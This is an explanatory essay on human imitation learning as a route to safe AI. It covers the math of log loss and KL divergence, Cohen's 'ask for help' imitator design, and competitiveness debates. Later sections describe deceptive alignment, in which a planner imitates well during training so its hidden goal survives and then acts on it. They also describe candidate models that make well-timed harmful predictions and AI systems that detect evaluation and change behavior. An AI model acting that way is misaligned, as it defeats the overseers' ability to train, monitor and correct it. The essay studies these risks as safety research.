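# Human imitation as a route to safe AI, and whether imitators can compete with general AI agents

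## What does it mean to build an AI by imitating people?

Human imitation means training a system to predict what a person would do in a given situation and then letting it act on the prediction. Machine-learning researchers call this imitation learning and have tried it on practical problems such as driving. People who work on AI safety are interested in it because it might keep an AI from doing things a person wouldn't. *Against mimicry*, an Arbital essay by the researcher Paul Christiano, describes the simplest version as a "copycat", whose main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend the idea against six arguments that an advanced imitator could cause human extinction. They point out that nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, so a machine that did would be imitating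 people very poorly.

A safe design also has to be one that somebody will build. In 2019, Michael Cohen proposed building a human imitator from recordings of people using computers. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, replied that an imitation accurate enough to be safe would probably cost more to create than an AI that pursues goals. Judging this exchange requires a few terms, most of which can be explained with the example of a shop clerk.

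### The clerk, the imitator and the agent

A customer writes to a furniture shop to ask for a refund because her table arrived scratched. A clerk reads the letter and grants or refuses her request. His habits amount to a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action, given everything observed and done so far. The rule uses probabilities because the clerk may decide differently on two very similar letters. He is the *demonstrator*, the person or group whose behaviour somebody records and copies.

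An *imitator* learns from a clerk's old letters to predict his actions, then acts by sampling from its predictions. If it predicts a 75% chance that he would grant a particular refund, it grants the refund with probability 75%. If it always took the most likely action instead, it would grant every refund of this kind, which the clerk doesn't do.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes imitation using two functions. The policy gives the probability of each action, conditional on the whole history. The environment gives the probability of each next observation, conditional on the history and the latest action. For someone answering customers' letters, the environment is the customers, the post and whatever else determines which letter arrives next. An imitator has to learn only the policy, but its replies still affect what it receives next. The paper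 gives the example of a sales representative who deals with clients by email, where nobody can restart a relationship after a bad message. Sorting photographs is easier in this respect because mislabeling one picture doesn't affect the next.

An *agent* chooses actions for their expected effect on a goal or reward, whether or not a person would choose them. Suppose the shop sets the reward at 1 if the customer orders again within a year and 0 if she does not. The system is then usually trained by *reinforcement learning* (RL), which makes actions more likely when they lead to higher reward. The system tries different replies, and the shop records which customers come back. If a false promise of free delivery brings back more customers than a quick refund, the training favors the false promise, even if the clerk would never have made it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio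 and colleagues, 2024) gives real examples of rewards with unintended results, including a simulated humanoid that was rewarded for walking and developed a crazy gait.

An imitator differs from an agent in the standard its actions have to meet, not in its machinery. Christiano notes that a planning algorithm may be a good tool for predicting which plan a person will follow, so an imitator can contain a planner. Hubinger (2020) observes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that imitation alone can produce goal-directed behaviour, because a copy of somebody who pursues goals will act that way too. By contrast, a system that worked out the clerk's goals from his letters and then pursued them by its own methods would be an agent, since it might do things that he never would.

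### Log loss and KL divergence

Training an imitator requires a score for its predictions, and the standard one is *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the imitator gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. If the imitator gave 50% to the action the clerk took, the loss is 1 bit. At 25% the loss is 2 bits, and at zero it is infinite.

Suppose the clerk grants 75% of refunds of this kind and refuses the rest. Four imitators with different predictions would score as follows, in bits.

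| Prediction (grant / refuse) | Loss when he grants | Loss when he refuses | Average loss | KL divergence from clerk to imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% / 25% | 0.42 | 2.00 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 50% / 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.01 | 6.64 | 1.67 | 0.86 |

If a person grants 75% of requests, an imitator that predicts a 99% chance of granting and one that predicts a 75% chance both correctly predict that granting is more likely. But the overconfident imitator has about twice the average log loss, because log loss rewards correct probabilities. An imitator that acts by sampling from its predictions needs correct probabilities to grant requests as often as the person does.

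Even the perfect imitator pays 0.81 bits a letter, because the clerk himself is not fully predictable. This floor is the *entropy* of his choice. What an imitator pays above the floor is the *KL divergence* from clerk to imitator, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Write p for the clerk's probabilities and q for the imitator's, and sum over the possible actions:

expected log loss = −Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log (p/q)

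The term −Σ p log p is the entropy, which depends only on the clerk. The term Σ p log (p/q) is the KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. For the imitator that predicts 50%, the entropy is 0.81 and the KL divergence is 0.19, which add up to 1.00. Training can reduce only the KL divergence. A lower KL divergence means higher *fidelity*, a closer match between the imitator's action probabilities and the demonstrator's.

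Researchers interpret the training curves of large models in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) fits a constant for each kind of data, representing the loss that no amount of computing power removes. On plausible assumptions, that constant estimates the entropy of the data, and the rest of the loss approximates the KL divergence from data to model. In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), the loss on text likewise settles at the entropy as the model's probabilities approach the true ones and the KL term goes to zero.

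The floor on the loss depends on what the imitator can see. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) separates uncertainty that more context would resolve from uncertainty that no context could. If the clerk refuses exactly those customers whose files show an earlier refund, an imitator without the files has 0.81 bits of uncertainty about each decision, while an imitator with them can predict every decision. A high loss can therefore mean that the imitator is poor, that the clerk is capricious, or that the imitator lacks relevant information.

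KL divergence also depends on direction, which matters a good deal for safety. If a clerk never threatens a customer with a lawsuit, and an imitator gives such a threat a probability of 1%, the divergence from clerk to imitator is about 0.014 bits, which would hardly show in training. The divergence from imitator to clerk is infinite, because the imitator sometimes does what the clerk never does. Log loss measures the divergence from clerk to imitator. Cohen and colleagues stress in their 2024 paper that imitation can typically be expected only to make this divergence small, which doesn't guarantee anything about the divergence in the other direction.

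A low divergence can even be the wrong goal. Christiano imagines a person who stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time, and a robot that can also stack them but needs ten seconds. The person never stacks that slowly, so if the robot stacks the blocks, its divergence from the person is infinite. If it fails on purpose every time, the divergence (measured from robot to person) is only log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. The robot therefore minimizes divergence by always dropping the blocks. Perfect copies don't have this problem, but Christiano expects most realistic systems to be unable to copy people exactly in any rich domain. For those systems, the outcome depends on how they approximate human behavior.

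### How language models combine the two methods

The AI systems in wide use today fall between pure imitators and pure agents. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict an enormous quantity of data, which produces a *base model*. Post-training then adapts the base model, partly by imitation of chosen examples and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalizes undesirable ones.

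Most companies don't publish the details of how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI described the whole process for one model family in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The team pre-trained the models on 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, academic papers, computer code and other natural sources. It then used another 100 billion tokens that focused on mathematics, code and question-answering, and included instructions and examples of step-by-step reasoning. It extended the models to longer documents before post-training. The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, took about 47 days to train up to the finished base model and about nine more for post-training. The team later ran the reinforcement learning for another 21 days, on fewer chips, to make an improved version.

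*OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines the three steps of this kind of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on pairs of prompts and responses, with the same next-token prediction loss as before. This is still imitation, but of a narrower set of examples. Direct preference optimization trains the model on pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a fixed rule to check the output, such as whether the answer to a sum is right. This step moves the model towards outputs that pass the check, whether or not a person has ever written them.

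The reinforcement learning can carry a penalty for drifting away from the earlier model, and the penalty is a KL divergence. In 2024 Cohen and colleagues described all leading language models as RL agents that such a penalty holds near a purely predictive base policy. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that strikes the best balance:

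new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The clerk's imitator refuses 25% of refunds. If the shop adds a reward of 1 for each refusal, since refusals save money, the new policy refuses 48% of the time with β = 1 and 95% of the time with β = 0.25, a weaker penalty. The new policy starts from the imitator's probabilities and shifts them toward actions with higher reward. An action that has zero probability under the base policy keeps zero probability, however large its reward.

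A base model imitates a person only in a loose sense. It learns from text by many writers, and the text it is continuing usually doesn't identify its writer. The model therefore imitates the population of writers, and each further line of text narrows down which part of that population it is imitating. Suppose half of the letters in its data come from a generous clerk who grants 90% of refunds and half from a strict clerk who grants 30%. With no clue to the writer, the best prediction is a 60% chance of a refund, which matches neither clerk. If the letter opens with a phrase that the generous clerk uses three times as often as the strict one, the odds that the generous clerk wrote it become three to one, and the predicted chance of a refund rises to 75%.

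Training a model to predict people in general has advantages over training it on a particular set of people. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) draws this contrast and notes that a predictive model may produce the work of a person it has never seen, if the text it is given implies that such a person is writing. But published text includes only what people chose to publish, which records little of how they work. Some training text also isn't written by people. The fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 include synthetic reasoning, and Bengio and colleagues describe a common method, distillation, in which one model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger one. If the stronger model was trained with reinforcement learning, the model copying it is still trained by imitation, but it is imitating an agent.

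### Competitiveness

A design is *competitive* if it can do the same work as the best alternative, at a similar cost and by a similar date. Hubinger splits this into two parts. Training competitiveness means that a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness means that the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do.

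A system that is easy to train may not perform well. An imitator of the clerk might be easy to train, because the shop already has his letters on file, but write no better than he does. An agent might eventually write better letters, but only after years of trial and error on real customers. Hubinger expected this sort of difficulty when reinforcement learning is used in complicated environments, where the system must gather data through its own actions and learns little from each attempt. He thought imitation of human language would probably be competitive to train for highly cognitive work such as general decision-making, though not for fine motor control. But he recognised that easier training would not help if language modelling could not produce a powerful system and reinforcement learning could. He made these judgements in 2020, without measurements to support them.

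*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) is more pessimistic about performance. It considers imitation unlikely to compete in the longer term, because a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, and imitators that have beaten people typically did the same things faster and more consistently. Recent progress partly fits that view. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 the gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when models are used, rather than from larger models alone. However, post-training includes both imitation and reinforcement learning, so the trend alone doesn't show which of them produced the gains.

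Whether imitators can compete matters because a safe design protects nobody if nobody uses it. A shop choosing between a careful imitator and a cheaper agent that brings in more orders will be tempted by the agent, and even if it resists, its competitors may not. Hubinger illustrates this with the proposal to "do nothing", which is quite safe in itself but leaves the world as dangerous as it would otherwise have been. He doesn't require a safe system to win every market, though. It could also be useful if it were powerful enough to help with research on making later systems safe. The 2018 paper, despite its doubts, allows that imitators might serve as such research assistants, but they would have to be good enough at research and exist before the dangerous agents do.

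## How would the proposed system of imitated humans work?

Michael Cohen described the system briefly in a 2019 post, *Just Imitate Humans?*, and added most of the detail in the comments, in reply to questions from Wei Dai. He hoped that enough imitated people could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI, which would only work if the imitators were built before such an AI. His design went through several versions, which differ mainly in when a real person has to step in.

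### Recording a household

Cohen proposed putting a group of people in a house with a computer. The computer would show them images, videos, sound files and other material, and they could respond at the keyboard. Whatever they did at the keyboard would be an action, and everything they saw or heard between two actions would be an observation. Cohen wanted happy people who would earnestly try to follow instructions. They would take turns at the computer so that everybody got time off, and they could work together. The tasks he had in mind included writing code, watching over computers and individuals, making money, and managing other imitations.

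The system next works out the household's policy from the record. It starts with a long list of candidate policies and gives each one a weight, the probability that it is the true policy. Whenever the household acts, the system multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave to the action, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. For example, the clerk in the furniture shop might have two candidate policies, each with a weight of 50%. Under the first, he grants a certain kind of refund 80% of the time, and under the second, 60%. The weights move to 57% and 43% if he grants the next refund, or to 33% and 67% if he refuses it.

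In Cohen's first version, the system does this until the record is long enough, then picks the candidate with the highest weight (the maximum a posteriori estimate) and freezes it. The machine then runs only that program, which makes it easy to copy. Cohen suggested giving faster programs a higher weight at the start so that the chosen program would also be fast. Its copies could then run much faster than a person thinks. He said that he was assuming unlimited computation and that a real system would need approximations.

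Relying on a single candidate reduces accuracy. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Cohen and colleagues (journal version 2022), compares the two options. If a predictor averages over all the candidates, its total error tends to grow with the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the true policy's starting weight. If it uses only the best candidate, its total error tends to grow with 1/w itself. If w is one in a million, the logarithm of 1/w is about 14, while 1/w is a million.

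Freezing also relies on the copies facing the sort of situation that the household faced, and their own actions may change that. A copy that manages a thousand other copies will soon get messages that no household ever got, and the frozen program can't be updated with what the household would do about them.

### Calling in the real people

In Cohen's second version, which he named HSIFAUH ("Humans Stepping In For An Uncertain HSIFAUH"), the people stay available, and at every step either they or the system picks the next action. When the people pick, the system updates its weights. The system samples its own actions from the *mixture*, which is the weighted average of all the candidates' predictions. It doesn't update on these actions, because they aren't evidence about the people.

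Several households can contribute to one record. Each has a number, which the system puts in front of every observation the household receives. To get an answer like one household 2 would give, the operator puts a 2 in front of the question. The system can therefore learn from every household's data and still imitate a particular one.

The system decides whether to call the people by calculating the *expected information gain*. This is how far their next action is expected to shift the weights, measured as the KL divergence from the new weights to the old. If the gain is above a threshold ε, the people choose the action, and otherwise the system does.

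The system calls the people only when the candidates disagree with each other. Unpredictability alone isn't a reason to call them, because seeing an unpredictable action may provide no information. If all the candidates agree that the household will settle a question by tossing a coin, seeing the result would leave the weights unchanged, so the system can toss its own coin.

Cohen stated a bound on how far the system can be from the people when it acts alone. The proof is short. Let wᵢ be the weight of candidate i, let pᵢ(a) be the probability it gives to action a, and let m(a) be the probability in the mixture. If the people take action a, the weight of candidate i changes from wᵢ to wᵢpᵢ(a)/m(a), so the logarithm of new weight over old is log(pᵢ(a)/m(a)). Averaging over the candidates with their new weights, and over the actions with the mixture's probabilities, gives:

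expected gain = Σₐ m(a) Σᵢ [wᵢpᵢ(a)/m(a)] log(pᵢ(a)/m(a)) = Σᵢ wᵢ KL(pᵢ‖m)

The expected gain is thus the weighted sum of each candidate's KL divergence to the mixture. None of the terms can be negative, so the true policy's term can't be larger than the whole sum. When the system acts alone, the sum is at most ε, and therefore:

KL(true policy‖m) ≤ ε / (weight of the true policy)

If ε is 0.001 bits and the true policy has a weight of 0.01, the limit on divergence is 0.1 bits. For a clerk who grants 75% of refund requests, this allows an imitator to grant about 88%. Once the true policy's weight reaches 0.5, the limit falls to 0.002 bits. But nobody can determine the limit by inspecting the machine, because nobody knows which candidate policy is the true one.

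A worse problem is that the bound covers only the divergence from the people to the imitator, which stays small even if the imitator occasionally threatens a lawsuit. Suppose the true candidate predicts that the clerk never does this, but has a weight of only 1%. A false candidate has the other 99% and predicts threats in 6.7% of his letters. The expected gain is then just under 0.001 bits, so the system doesn't call the clerk, and about one letter in fifteen contains a threat. The system wouldn't discover its mistake from these letters, because it learns only when the clerk acts.

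Dai noticed that if the system sampled a new candidate at each step, it might answer one question as though the weather were good and the next as though it were bad. Cohen replied that it could keep the same candidate until the next time a person acted. What the system did after a person acted could still contradict what it did before, but he expected such contradictions to become rarer.

He also said nobody could tractably calculate the expected gain exactly, and that ordinary neural networks offer no obvious way to extract the uncertainty it depends on. He thought an approximation would make the system less efficient but not unsafe. That seems right if the approximation makes the system call on people too often, but if it underestimates the gain, the system will act alone when it should have asked.

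### Using the lowest plausible probability

The rule in the 2022 paper deals with the lawsuit example by using the lowest of the candidates' probabilities instead of their average.

1. Rank the candidates by weight. Keep a candidate if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the candidates above it, where α is a small number chosen in advance.
2. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of the remaining candidates gives it. The imitator takes the action, without help, with that probability.
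3. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the paper in 2021, Cohen summed this up as asking for help when plausible models disagree about probabilities. (He and others later proposed the same rule as a restraint on reinforcement learning.)

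If the two candidates for the clerk's policy instead have weights of 90% and 10%, and α is 0.05, both stay in. The second has 10% of the combined weight, which is more than 5%.

| | Grant | Refuse | Ask the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A (weight 90%) | 80% | 20% | |
| Candidate B (weight 10%) | 60% | 40% | |
| Imitator | 60% | 20% | 20% |

If candidate A is the true policy, the clerk grants refunds for 80% of the letters that reach him. Customers therefore get a refund 60% + (20% × 80%) = 76% of the time, compared with 80% if the clerk answered every letter. Each of his answers favors candidate A by 0.13 bits on average, and it takes a little over 1 bit to push candidate B below the cutoff. After about eight answers, or about forty letters, the imitator stops asking him and behaves exactly like candidate A.

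If candidate B were the true policy but an unlucky run of answers had eliminated it, the imitator would still behave like candidate A and would have no opportunity to learn that B was correct.

In the lawsuit example, the true candidate remains under consideration as long as α is no more than 0.01. The lowest probability that any remaining candidate assigns to a threat is zero, so the imitator never makes a threat on its own. It refers 6.7% of the letters to the clerk, who never makes threats either.

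### How strong are the guarantees?

This rule's safety depends on the true policy staying among the remaining candidates. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of it ever dropping out is at most α/w, where w is its starting weight. If candidate B is the true policy and starts with a weight of 10%, an α of 0.05 allows up to a 50% chance of failure. They advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below w.

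While the true policy is still among those the imitator considers, the imitator is no more likely than the demonstrator to take any given action on its own. An action's total probability can exceed the demonstrator's only because the imitator sometimes asks the demonstrator. If it asks with probability θ, the total is at most (1 + θ) times the action's probability with the demonstrator in charge. Refusals in the example reach this limit, rising from 20% to 24%, a factor of 1.2. Over a hundred steps with a 1% chance of asking at each, any particular course of events becomes at most 2.7 times as likely. Anything the demonstrator would never do still has zero probability, however many steps there are.

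Unlike ordinary training by log loss, this controls the KL divergence from imitator to demonstrator. The paper shows that this divergence, divided by the number of steps, goes to zero over time. The result requires the environment and the demonstrator to be "fair", which roughly means that neither responds differently depending on whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose the earlier actions.

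The guarantee is much weaker for events that are rare but possible. By the theorem, an event that is sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator in charge is also unlikely with the imitator in charge, but "sufficiently" can mean extremely unlikely. With two possible actions, a true policy with a starting weight of 0.1, an α of 0.01, and a thousand steps, the bound drops below 100% only for events that the demonstrator would cause with a probability under about 1 in 10^34,500. It therefore doesn't cover a one-in-a-billion catastrophe. The bound is this weak because the event might be one in which the imitator asks for help far longer than expected, and the proof has to allow for this. The imitator wouldn't necessarily cause such a catastrophe, but the theorem can't rule it out.

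The result on how often the imitator asks for help has a similar character. Write θₜ for the probability of asking at step t, and |A| for the number of possible actions. Then:

expected value of Σₜ θₜ³ ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

Because the sum is finite, the imitator must ask less and less often, though it never has to stop asking. If the probability of asking were 1/√t at step t, the sum would be finite, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps.

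In practice it may do far better. The paper includes a simulation of a travel agency where an employee recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. For each recommendation she makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Her chance of saying yes to each one is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client, so there are 3¹² (about half a million) candidate policies. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly come from the wrong probabilities.

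In twenty runs of 32,768 steps each, with α set at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked her an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever left. Those requests amounted to about 4% of the recommendations, since most steps didn't call for one.

The imitator is very cautious in the meantime. A thousand steps into one run, the true policy gave one combination of choices a probability of 22%, but another plausible candidate gave it 11%, so the imitator would choose it unaided only 11% of the time. If all the candidates start with equal weights, the theorem's limit for this simulation is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to constrain a run of 32,768 steps. The good result comes from the simulation's setup, where the candidates are easy to tell apart and one of them is exactly right.

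In the discussion of Cohen's 2021 post, Paul Christiano raised the opposite case, in which a great many false candidates agree with the true policy almost everywhere, but each goes wrong on a different occasion. Each question to the demonstrator then eliminates very few of them, and the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w. Cohen accepted that the bound could be no better than this and that the one he had proved was worse. But he found the case preposterous as a description of real learning, at least early on. If half of the candidates get each answer wrong, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of 1/w.

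Christiano worried about candidates that predict people well until a harmful prediction would do the most damage. He thought the models might be a trillion bits long, so it wouldn't be surprising if the true policy took 100 bits more to describe than an effective candidate of this kind. That difference would give the harmful candidate about 10³⁰ times the starting weight of the true policy, and asking people that many questions is impossible. Cohen guessed that the harmful candidate would be longer, since it has to work out both what the person would do and when to depart from it. Christiano answered that a program can be shorter than one it contains, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it.

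The researcher Vanessa Kosoy suggested a different rule for the simple case of two possible actions and people who always respond in the same way. The system adds up the starting weights of the surviving candidates that favor each action. If one action leads by more than the total weight that harmful candidates could have, the system takes it. Otherwise, it asks. Christiano agreed that this settled the number of questions for the simple case, but only in terms of the ratio between the weight of the harmful candidates and the weight of the true one. He thought there was a significant chance that this ratio was also 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He also wondered whether it was safe for a system to stop and wait for an answer if many systems might do so at the same time.

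### What nobody can yet build

All the theorems assume that the true policy is on the list of candidates. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is infeasible in many real settings, because a computer model of a person will always differ somewhat from that person. They think it plausible that a list that includes a close approximation would be nearly as safe, but leave it for others to prove. Choosing α requires an estimate of the true policy's starting weight, and they have no general advice on how to make that estimate.

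The most natural list would contain every computer program that represents a policy, with higher weights for shorter programs. No algorithm can compute the imitator from this list, because there is no general way to tell which programs will ever produce an answer. Restricting the list to programs that run in linear time (proportional to the length of the history) makes the imitator computable. It's still hopelessly impractical, because there are more than 10³⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits to consider, and a program that imitates a person would surely be longer.

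The rule also needs several candidates at once, possibly as many as 1/α. Christiano observed that training a neural network is more like searching for the single best candidate, and that an efficient system would probably run just one most of the time. When Dai asked how to build HSIFAUH with machine learning, Cohen said he didn't know, but he expected it to rely on whatever methods other teams were using to make reinforcement learning powerful.

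### People who can't remember

More computing power wouldn't solve the memory problem that Dai raised. Suppose a copy works a hundred times as fast as a person. In eight hours it does 800 hours of work, or twenty working weeks. If it then reaches a decision it has to ask about, the real person on call has seen almost none of that work.

This affects what the system learns, because it updates its weights only when a real person acts. The candidates that best predict these actions describe somebody who never saw most of the inputs or has forgotten them, so the copies increasingly resemble a person with amnesia as the imitation improves.

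Cohen first replied by dropping one of his proposed tasks, learning new skills from a textbook. He thought the others would still be feasible, because the people on call could look back over the record before choosing an action. He expected competent work even if they had time to read only the last hundred or so steps.

Dai asked whether, to write a computer program, the person would have to read the last hundred actions, guess what the copy was trying to do, and then do what they would do with that goal. Cohen said this was roughly right, but that the person could search the record for the message that started the project, and the code could be well commented.

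Dai then said that perfect imitation under this arrangement would amount to a person writing a program who forgets everything between steps but can read the earlier actions and leave notes, and that such a person can't program as well as a normal one. Cohen said the description was correct, with the one qualification that a single action could be a large chunk of the program instead of one character. This is a significant concession, because although a task that fits into one action loses nothing, a long project suffers at every break, and long projects are where fast copies would be most useful.

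Larger actions also make the asking rule less effective. The limit on questions is proportional to the number of possible actions. A 100-character keyboard gives 100 possible actions if each action is one character, and 10²⁰⁰⁰ if each is a chunk of 1,000 characters. Two candidates that differ slightly on each character may also give very different probabilities to a whole page, in which case the imitator has to ask about nearly every page.

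A person who has just stepped in remembers doing so and will act differently from one who hasn't. Dai suggested telling the candidates whether a person chose the last action. Cohen agreed, and said they might as well know who chose each earlier action too. The 2022 paper includes such a record. However, its theorems on KL divergence and unlikely events require a fair demonstrator, and a person who remembers only the steps they chose themselves isn't fair in that sense. The theorems would therefore apply only if the people on call ignored their own memories and worked entirely from the written record.

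The frozen version in Cohen's original post avoids this loss because the household sees everything in its own record and can remember it. But the household may have spent only a few months at the computer. A fast copy would accumulate more experience than that within days, and the record has no examples of how the household would use a longer memory.

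## How accurate must an imitation be to be safe?

The more closely an imitator must match people to be safe, the more it costs to build. Imitation might be affordable if a rough copy is safe enough, but it might never compete with general AI agents if only a near-perfect copy is safe.

Cohen and Hutter give the most optimistic answer in a paper published in *AI Magazine* in November 2025. Their argument only requires an imitator to avoid one gross mistake, which is taking control of humanity and then letting everyone die. They note that nobody has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. An advanced imitator should be hard to distinguish from a person, so it should not make a mistake that would easily give it away.

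Since training pushes an imitator toward something safe, Cohen and Hutter think anyone who predicts catastrophe has to justify every step of the story. They examine six such stories, most of which involve part of the imitator taking control of the rest, and find a gap in each. They conclude that regulators can safely treat imitators differently from agents that plan over the long term.

### Could an imitator learn to plan too well?

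In a 2019 post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger described one way imitation could be dangerous. People plan, so a flexible learner that copies their decisions should end up with something like their planning process. It probably won't get the process exactly right, and a planner that is slightly wrong might be dangerous. For example, a person may plan only a certain distance ahead, and the learner may pick up the planning without the limit.

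Cohen and Hutter restate the argument in terms of simplicity. "Accomplish X" is often a shorter description than "accomplish X as a human would", so a learner biased toward short descriptions might learn the first. That would be dangerous because the best way to accomplish almost anything may include taking control of everyone who could interfere.

They reply that the record would rule this out, because no human has ever behaved that way. People try hard when they spend hours agonizing over the wording of a paper, but that is very different from seizing the world's resources to perfect it.

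The arithmetic of log loss supports them. Suppose that a perfect planner for keeping customers takes 1,000 fewer bits to describe than the clerk in the furniture shop. The planner gets that advantage only once. It falls behind an accurate model of the clerk by 6.2 bits each time he does something to which the model assigned a 75% probability and the planner assigned 1%. About 160 such actions use up the advantage.

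A learner might still conclude that people act like people in most situations but optimally in the few where the recorded actions happened to be the best ones. Cohen and Hutter think this would be a strangely complicated explanation of the data. No one could collect a record of only optimal actions either, since people generally can't recognize them.

These replies work well for a system that compares complete candidates with the whole record, as the one in Cohen's 2019 post does. Krueger thought an early version of the reply was very good, though he hadn't decided whether it was decisive. He was thinking of neural networks, and he pictured their training as a series of sudden insights, mixed with memorization of whatever the insights don't explain. A network might learn to plan before it learns that people plan a short way ahead, with rules of thumb and restrictions, and it could be dangerous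 in the meantime.

Whether this matters depends partly on when the system starts to act. A system that developers freeze and release after training has time to get through the dangerous period first, but one that acts while it is still learning may not. It's also hard to tell whether the period is over. If a clerk seldom reaches the limits of his planning, his letters contain little evidence of where those limits are, so a network that hasn't learned them will have nearly the same average loss as one that has.

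Krueger wasn't sure how serious the problem is. He said that mistakes in copying might be fairly harmless, and that designers could choose a kind of model that can't represent planning.

A reader commenting on *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* proposed a test in which a second system is trained to tell an imitator from the person it imitates. If the imitator tried to seize an AI laboratory by force, which the person could do but never does, the second system should detect it. To detect subtler plans, the second system would need access to the imitator's internal workings and would have to be at least as capable as the imitator. Krueger didn't expect anyone to have such an ideal judge in the coming decades.

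This is a weak point in Cohen and Hutter's argument too. A completed takeover is easy to distinguish from human behavior, but training scores one action at a time, and the first steps toward a takeover might be emails that an ordinary person could have written.

### Could a planner hide during training?

The most troubling case is a planner that imitates people well because it's waiting for training to end. Evan Hubinger and four co-authors called this deceptive alignment in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). A deceptively aligned system understands what its training rewards and pursues it as a means to some other goal. Cohen and Hutter adapt the idea to imitation as follows.

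1. The network contains a planner with a goal of its own.
2. The planner works out that it is part of a program on a computer, that training will change it if it predicts people badly, and that its outputs will affect the world once training is over.
3. It predicts people accurately during training so that its goal survives.
4. After training, it acts on its goal.

One reader of Cohen's 2019 post explained how training a network to imitate people might produce an agent whose values differ from theirs. At first the network is a collection of rules of thumb. To imitate people better, it has to become more like an agent, but the first agent to form will have only roughly human values. Further training could correct those values, or it could make the agent smarter, so that it predicts what people would do and copies that while keeping its odd values. The reader thought the second outcome more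 likely.

Cohen and Hutter observe that the 2019 paper's examples all concern reinforcement learning, and that the paper claims only that deception might happen. They then make two objections to the adapted version.

They first deny that the planner would come to hold the beliefs in step 2. Training keeps a planner only if it helps the network predict people, and to do that, the planner needs to understand only what its choices do inside the current computation. It never observes those choices changing anything outside that computation. It may know a lot about the Earth, because people live there, but still have no reason to think that it can act on the Earth or that anything it affects will outlast the next training step.

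This objection was probably easier to accept before language models became so capable. Their training text includes descriptions of how people train language models, so the relevant facts are at least available to them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a paper from the research organization LawZero, cites recent evidence that AI systems can detect evaluation, and possibly training, and adjust their behavior in response. However, developers usually train such systems partly by reinforcement learning, which gives a system practice at affecting things. The evidence therefore weakens the claim that these beliefs are unnatural, but it doesn't show that a pure imitator would form them.

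Cohen and Hutter also argue that the planner couldn't prevent its own removal during training. Some part of the network must predict people, and during training the planner only has to approve that part's prediction every time. A network that replaced the planner with a fixed "yes" would be simpler, would predict just as well, and could put the freed parameters to better use. If the planner shares its parameters with the part that predicts people, training should gradually erode it, much as a network that identifies both pictures and music would lose its ability to identify music if it were then trained only on pictures.

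They don't consider this argument conclusive, since it depends on how engineers arrange the network. The rock is also a problem, because if the planner's approval is so firm that small changes to its parameters don't affect the output, training on prediction error will barely change those parameters. Removing them would then require some separate pressure, such as the common practice of shrinking parameters that contribute nothing. Cohen has suggested penalizing programs that are slow or use a lot of memory for the same purpose. But the hidden planner might not be much slower than an honest imitator if both use most of their computation to predict people.

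Cohen and Hutter's other four targets are less closely tied to how networks learn:

- Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that good prediction requires goal-directed choices about what to think about, and that whatever makes those choices would want more resources.
- Christiano suggested in 2016 that some accurate explanations of the data involve distant intelligent beings who broadcast it and will slip in a well-timed falsehood, a relative of the harmful candidates he later raised against Cohen's asking rule.
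- The writer Gwern Branwen imagined in 2022 that an imitator might take itself to be a superintelligent character in a story and follow the plot, though a human author wouldn't know how to write a plan that worked.
- Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that anything able to simulate human reasoning about means and ends must contain that ability itself, to which Cohen and Hutter reply that computing a plan isn't the same as carrying it out.

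### Which comes first, the imitation or the optimization?

Christiano distinguishes harmless planners from dangerous ones by whether their optimization results from imitation or causes it. A harmless system plans because it is copying someone who plans, such as a clerk planning his week. A dangerous one, such as the hidden planner, is pursuing some goal and copies people because it has worked out that doing so serves that goal.

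Christiano accepts that imitation could eventually produce systems of the second kind, but he asks whether that happens before or after imitators become more capable than people. He thought that the language models of the time were clearly of the first kind. It was much easier to get one to solve a hard problem by having it imitate a person solving the problem than by contriving a text it could predict only by finding the solution. He took each stronger model of the first kind as weak evidence that the change would come later.

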